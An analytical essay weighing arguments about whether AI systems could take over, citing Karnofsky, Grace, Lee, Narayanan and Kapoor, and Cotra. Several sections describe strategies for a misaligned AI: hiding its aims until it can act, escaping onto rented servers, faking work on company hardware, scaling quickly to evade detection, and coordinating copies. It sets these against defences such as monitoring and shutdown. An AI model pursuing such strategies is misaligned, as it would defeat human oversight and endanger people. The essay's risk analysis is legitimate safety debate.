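Karnofsky expects people to give AIs most of their physical power, by including them in company decisions and letting them control robots and weapons. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well, so their numbers grow. A few get caught stealing or lying, but people don't stop using AI. He compares the AIs to a population that doesn't rise up until it sees a chance to win together.

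In this version, the AIs don't have to recruit anyone to buy robots or find a secret place to put them. Karnofsky thinks they could defend a piece of territory fairly easily if they already operate enough weapons. The AIs would still have to keep the machines working after the owners tried to revoke their access.

People might also hesitate to switch off AIs that ran the lorries, the warehouses and much of the power grid, because doing so could leave cities without food. Officials would have to weigh that harm against a takeover they only suspected. Karnofsky adds that people who shut down misbehaving AIs might struggle to get any value from their servers and robots afterwards, while the AIs at the headquarters kept growing.

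Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations would hand over so much to an unsafe system, because it would first have to perform well in jobs where less was at stake. For example, an organisation wouldn't put a robot in charge of a factory if it had stolen paperclips when asked to fetch them as quickly as possible. This argument works well against stories about AIs that misunderstand simple orders, but less well against Karnofsky, whose AIs pass every test by hiding their aims until they can act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AIs to help detect it. They explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover giving AI control of military systems, which would matter most in a fight.

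Karnofsky thinks that being cautious and running very few AIs wouldn't remove the danger either. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Plenty of computers would be available, so one AI that escaped could copy itself onto a few servers, earn money and rent more, with little competition. To an outsider, this might look like some people renting computers to trade shares. But the escaped AI would begin without any robots, weapons or friendly AIs in important jobs, and people would depend on AI so little that they could switch all of it off.

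### The people an AI still needs

However an AI gained power, it would need people or machines to maintain its computers. If it killed everyone, it would soon stop working unless it already had self-building microscopic machinery or a large robot workforce.

This is a strong argument against early extinction by an AI that wants to survive. It doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care about surviving, or one that wrongly thinks it is ready. It also doesn't rule out an AI that keeps people alive and controls them.

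Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier research supplied the framework for Karnofsky's headcount, proposes treating AI's independence from people as a milestone. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines this as the point when a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, which she thinks is plausible within 5 to 10 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, an Asterisk debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she said it was more likely than not within 10 years. Lee called that timeline "pretty unlikely" but found it hard to give a number.

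Cotra also expects self-sufficiency to come late and thinks weaker milestones may be more useful for policy. One could ask how many people a given population of AIs needs, and whether those people must be experts or could follow the AIs' directions. This probably varies a lot by job. The chipmaker TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, many of them specialists, while an AI could talk an ordinary electrician through much of the work in a data centre.

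The AI would also need some of these people sooner than others. The times below are rough guesses for a data centre whose human helpers all stopped work on the same day.

| What the data centre needs | When it would run short |
| --- | --- |
| Electricity | Minutes to days, depending on batteries and stored fuel |
| Repairs to cooling and wiring | Days to months |
| Replacement drives and power supplies | Months, or longer with a good stock of spares |
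| New chips | Years |

If 10 percent of the remaining chips failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. So an AI would have to replace power-station workers immediately but could put off replacing chip engineers. It could also take chips from other data centres, and its robots could build crude new robots from car parts. But each generation of machines might be less precise than the last, and the AI would have to learn to make good parts before its original tools wore out.

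Chips would probably be the hardest to replace. Human chip makers use extremely complicated machines because they need to produce enormous numbers of chips cheaply. An AI that was less worried about cost might draw the patterns with electron beams, which is much slower but may need simpler equipment, so it might not have to copy today's whole supply chain. But even a simpler plant needs very pure chemicals and silicon, and nobody has shown that a small group of robots could run one.

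An AI could avoid the problem by waiting, but it has more reason to hurry while people are still in control. Its developer may retrain it or replace it with a newer model, and another AI may get ahead of it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* says there is no hurry, but that applies only after people have lost control.

The AI could also keep people working. Most employees already follow instructions from a computer system, and police officers arrest people because a database lists a warrant. During the Second World War, Germany took a large share of occupied France's output for four years, relying heavily on French officials and workers. So people don't necessarily stop working when a hostile power takes over. But Germany had soldiers in France, and the French needed wages and food. An AI would need its own way to punish refusal, or would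 have to leave people comfortable enough that few wanted to refuse.

### Small enough to hide

A small operation is easy to hide but can't do much. Karnofsky's assumption that one copy needs $10^{14}$ operations per second gives an idea of the trade-off. If a chip performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and uses one kilowatt, including cooling, which is roughly right for recent hardware at full capacity, ten copies could share it, each using 100 watts.

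| Electricity supply | Copies it could run | Who else uses about this much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 kilowatts | 100 | Eight American homes |
| 1 megawatt | 10,000 | 800 American homes |
| 100 megawatts | 1 million | A large data centre |
| 30 gigawatts | 300 million | Britain, on average |

A hidden site with 10,000 skilled copies could do a lot of hacking or research. But the most striking part of Karnofsky's argument involves several hundred million copies, which would need 30,000 such sites, each with a lease and an electricity bill. Better software could reduce the power each copy needs, as Karnofsky expects, but real systems don't use their chips at full capacity, which would increase it. The table covers only computers, and factories would add deliveries, scrap, noise and staff.

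Growing quickly would help an AI avoid discovery. Suppose the chance of discovery per year is proportional to the size of the operation, with *k* as the rate per megawatt. If the operation grows from size $S_0$ to size $S_1$ and doubles every *T* years, its chance of remaining hidden throughout is

$$e^{-kT(S_1 - S_0)/\ln 2}.$$

With an invented *k* of 0.001, an operation that grows from 1 to 1,000 megawatts and doubles every year has a 24 percent chance of staying hidden. If it doubles every six months, the chance rises to 49 percent. If it doubles every year but stops at 100 megawatts, the chance is 87 percent. Final size matters most because half of the operation's exposure comes during the last doubling. An AI would therefore benefit greatly from a weapon or invention that made a small headquarters strong enough, which is one reason arguments about microscopic machinery matter so much.

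Karnofsky's idea of faking normal work on a company's servers avoids much of this problem. The company has already bought the chips and pays for the electricity, so a secret project wouldn't add a new building or a strange power bill. But the company expects results, so the AIs would have to either do their assigned work with fewer resources or fake profits as well as activity. If they faked the product too, customers would eventually notice.

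The other way to avoid the trade-off is to grow openly. If robots can run a data centre more cheaply, companies will want to buy them, and people will help with whatever the robots can't do yet. The robot part of the economy might eventually outbid everyone else for land, security guards and lobbyists. People could be displaced gradually, as English villagers were when landlords enclosed the common land, with no single day when it made sense to fight.

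The best answer to the claim that a large project would give itself away is probably that the work could look ordinary. For example, a lorry delivering servers to a data centre with planning permission doesn't alarm anyone. The AI would only have to hide its intentions, and it wouldn't need to hide those if they weren't yet hostile.

But openly growing a robot company doesn't make the AI that runs it the owner. Grace notes that AI systems probably won't be paid, because they don't need wages to do the work they were trained for, and that their human owners will keep the proceeds. For the AI to gain power this way, the owners must lose the practical ability to dismiss it. That could happen if replacing it became too expensive, or if nobody else understood the business. Growth makes both more likely, but doesn't by itself show that either has happened.

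### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. They describe two steps to disaster, in which increasing capability leads to increasing power and increasing power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step is almost impossible to prevent, so they concentrate on giving powerful AIs the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable AIs from becoming too powerful, by limiting their access, monitoring them and building in automatic shutdowns.

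They support this by arguing that modern people are powerful because of technology, not because their brains are better than their ancestors'. Grace makes the same point with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, might spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob, an average person in modern America, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has more power because he can use what millions of others have discovered and built.

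Grace infers from the Manhattan Project that an AI somewhat cleverer than a person shouldn't be expected to invent much better weapons by itself. The project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. This is a good objection to a scenario with a single slightly superhuman AI. It is weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, because several hundred million copies of an AI would be more like a society than a person. Grace herself thinks AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing knowledge and coordinating.

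However, she points out that much of Bob's power comes from rights such as owning property, signing contracts and voting. People may not give AIs those rights. They may also refuse to hire an AI whose aims they can't check, even if it does better work, and instead hire a person who uses less independent software.

Grace also asks how much of AIs' thinking would serve their own purposes. If 300 million copies spent 99.9 percent of their time on assigned work, the remaining time would equal that of 300,000 full-time copies, which is still a lot. The assigned work might also serve the AIs' purposes if it included writing the security software.

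Grace's hardest question for proponents is why the argument doesn't also apply to large companies. Companies pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual can, yet they haven't overpowered humanity. Proponents can answer that companies consist of people, who leak documents, go on strike and don't want to die. This reply is sound, but it makes the danger depend on AIs no longer needing people, which is much harder to achieve than being cleverer than people. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she can't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

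Lee raises a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI). He expects superhuman AI and accepts that nobody can reliably make it follow instructions, but thinks the weakest part of their case is the claim that such an AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and codebreakers such as Alan Turing helped win the Second World War, but they didn't end up in charge. Using their ideas required factories and radio stations, which governments controlled. A rogue AI, he argues, would likewise start with far fewer resources than the institutions it wanted to defeat.

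The scientists weren't trying to take over. Their example shows that brilliance doesn't automatically bring power, but not what would happen if the experts all wanted power and their rulers couldn't do without them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's supporting claim that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas also looks weaker than it did in 2025, because speed seemed to explain most of AI's lead over expert persuaders in the debating experiments described earlier. They specifically predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. The experiments don't settle that, because giving a few pence to charity costs so little.

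*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The first point is correct, since a technology could spread slowly for 20 years and still end up able to resist its owners. But slow spread gives people more chances to notice problems and limit what the systems can reach, whether or not AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity.

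### AI on both sides

Defenders would have AI too. Lee points out that a person playing against a chess program can run a copy of the same program and have about a 50 percent chance of winning. He thinks the best AI should be compared with people advised by the second-best AI. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly better than the cleverest people, and rivals to catch up within months.

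Even odds would not be very reassuring with civilisation at stake. But the two sides wouldn't start out equal, as in chess, because governments already have the armies, power stations and courts. Governments are at a disadvantage in having to act through people. An AI adviser might take minutes to correctly recommend cutting off a data centre, and officials might then take two days to decide whether to believe it.

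Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use them. This works best for software that its owner can examine and update. The attacks on water utilities showed that some owners leave equipment exposed for months after a warning, and a better tool for finding weaknesses won't help an owner who doesn't act on the results.

Karnofsky answers that the defenders' AIs might join the other side. If AIs in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with each other, he argues, it doesn't help that many companies and governments have their own. The outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs compared with people. He thinks the AIs would have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other.

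AIs could easily email each other, but they would need compatible aims to work together. Two systems can both disagree with people and still disagree with each other. An AI that wanted to run the world's factories for its own purposes might prefer human rule to a rival's. It would also have to trust its allies' promise to share power after they won, which no court could enforce.

Copies of a single model might find it easier to cooperate, since they would probably have similar aims and could predict each other's decisions. In AISI's tests, later agents cooperated in a simple way by finding and using the accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. But similarity also makes any failure more likely to be total, because if one copy would report the plot when asked to join, the others probably would too.

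Lee expects people to be able to give copies of a leading model different goals through instructions or extra training. If that works reliably, one copy can go rogue without the others turning against people. If the training changes only how the copies behave under observation, the defenders could have thousands of AI advisers that all give the same bad advice. Karnofsky's essay assumes from the start that the AIs are coordinated, so it doesn't settle which outcome is more likely.

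He also doubts that early warnings would be enough. Civil wars and revolutions have warning signs, but people can start fighting very quickly once they think they can win. This would limit the value of AI advisers that only spot trouble after it begins. Defenders could still reduce an AI's access years earlier.

### Five routes with the same last steps

The example of ten routes near the start assumed that they failed either independently or all at the same point. Real routes would probably share some steps and differ in others. Suppose there are five routes, each with six steps, and each step has a 70 percent chance of success. These numbers are purely illustrative. If every step is independent, one route succeeds with probability $0.7^6$, or about 12 percent, and the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is

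$$1 - (1 - 0.7^6)^5 \approx 47\%.$$

Now suppose that four of the six steps are the same for every route. They might be staying hidden until it is too late to intervene, securing electricity, keeping the machines repaired and surviving an attack. If the AI fails at one of these, all five routes fail. The chance falls to

$$0.7^4 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.7^2)^5\right] \approx 23\%.$$

More routes would hardly help. Even with a thousand of them, the chance couldn't exceed $0.7^4$, or 24 percent.

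| Chance of success at each step | Five independent routes | Four steps in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 8% | 5% |
| 70% | 47% | 23% |
| 90% | 98% | 66% |

The result is too sensitive to the 70 percent figure to use as a forecast. It also depends on how many steps the plan is divided into. Splitting each step in two but still giving each half a 70 percent chance would make any plan look much less likely to succeed, so smaller steps need higher chances.

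Success at different steps may also be linked, which would raise the AI's overall chance. A system clever enough to hide for years is probably also good at organising repairs. In the extreme case, where one unknown fact about the AI's ability decides all six steps, a route has a 70 percent chance of success instead of 12 percent. A sceptic who multiplies six separate probabilities may therefore be counting the same doubt six times. But the chance of surviving an attack depends on the defenders' decisions as well as the AI's ability.

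A demonstration in which an AI hires a courier or moves a robotic arm provides evidence about the steps that differ between routes. Even if such evidence made those steps certain, the overall chance in this calculation would rise only from 23 to 24 percent, because the four steps common to all the routes would still be at 70 percent each. Raising each of the common steps to 90 percent instead would bring the overall chance to 63 percent, but the evidence for that would have to come from an AI that kept its machines running while people were trying to stop it.
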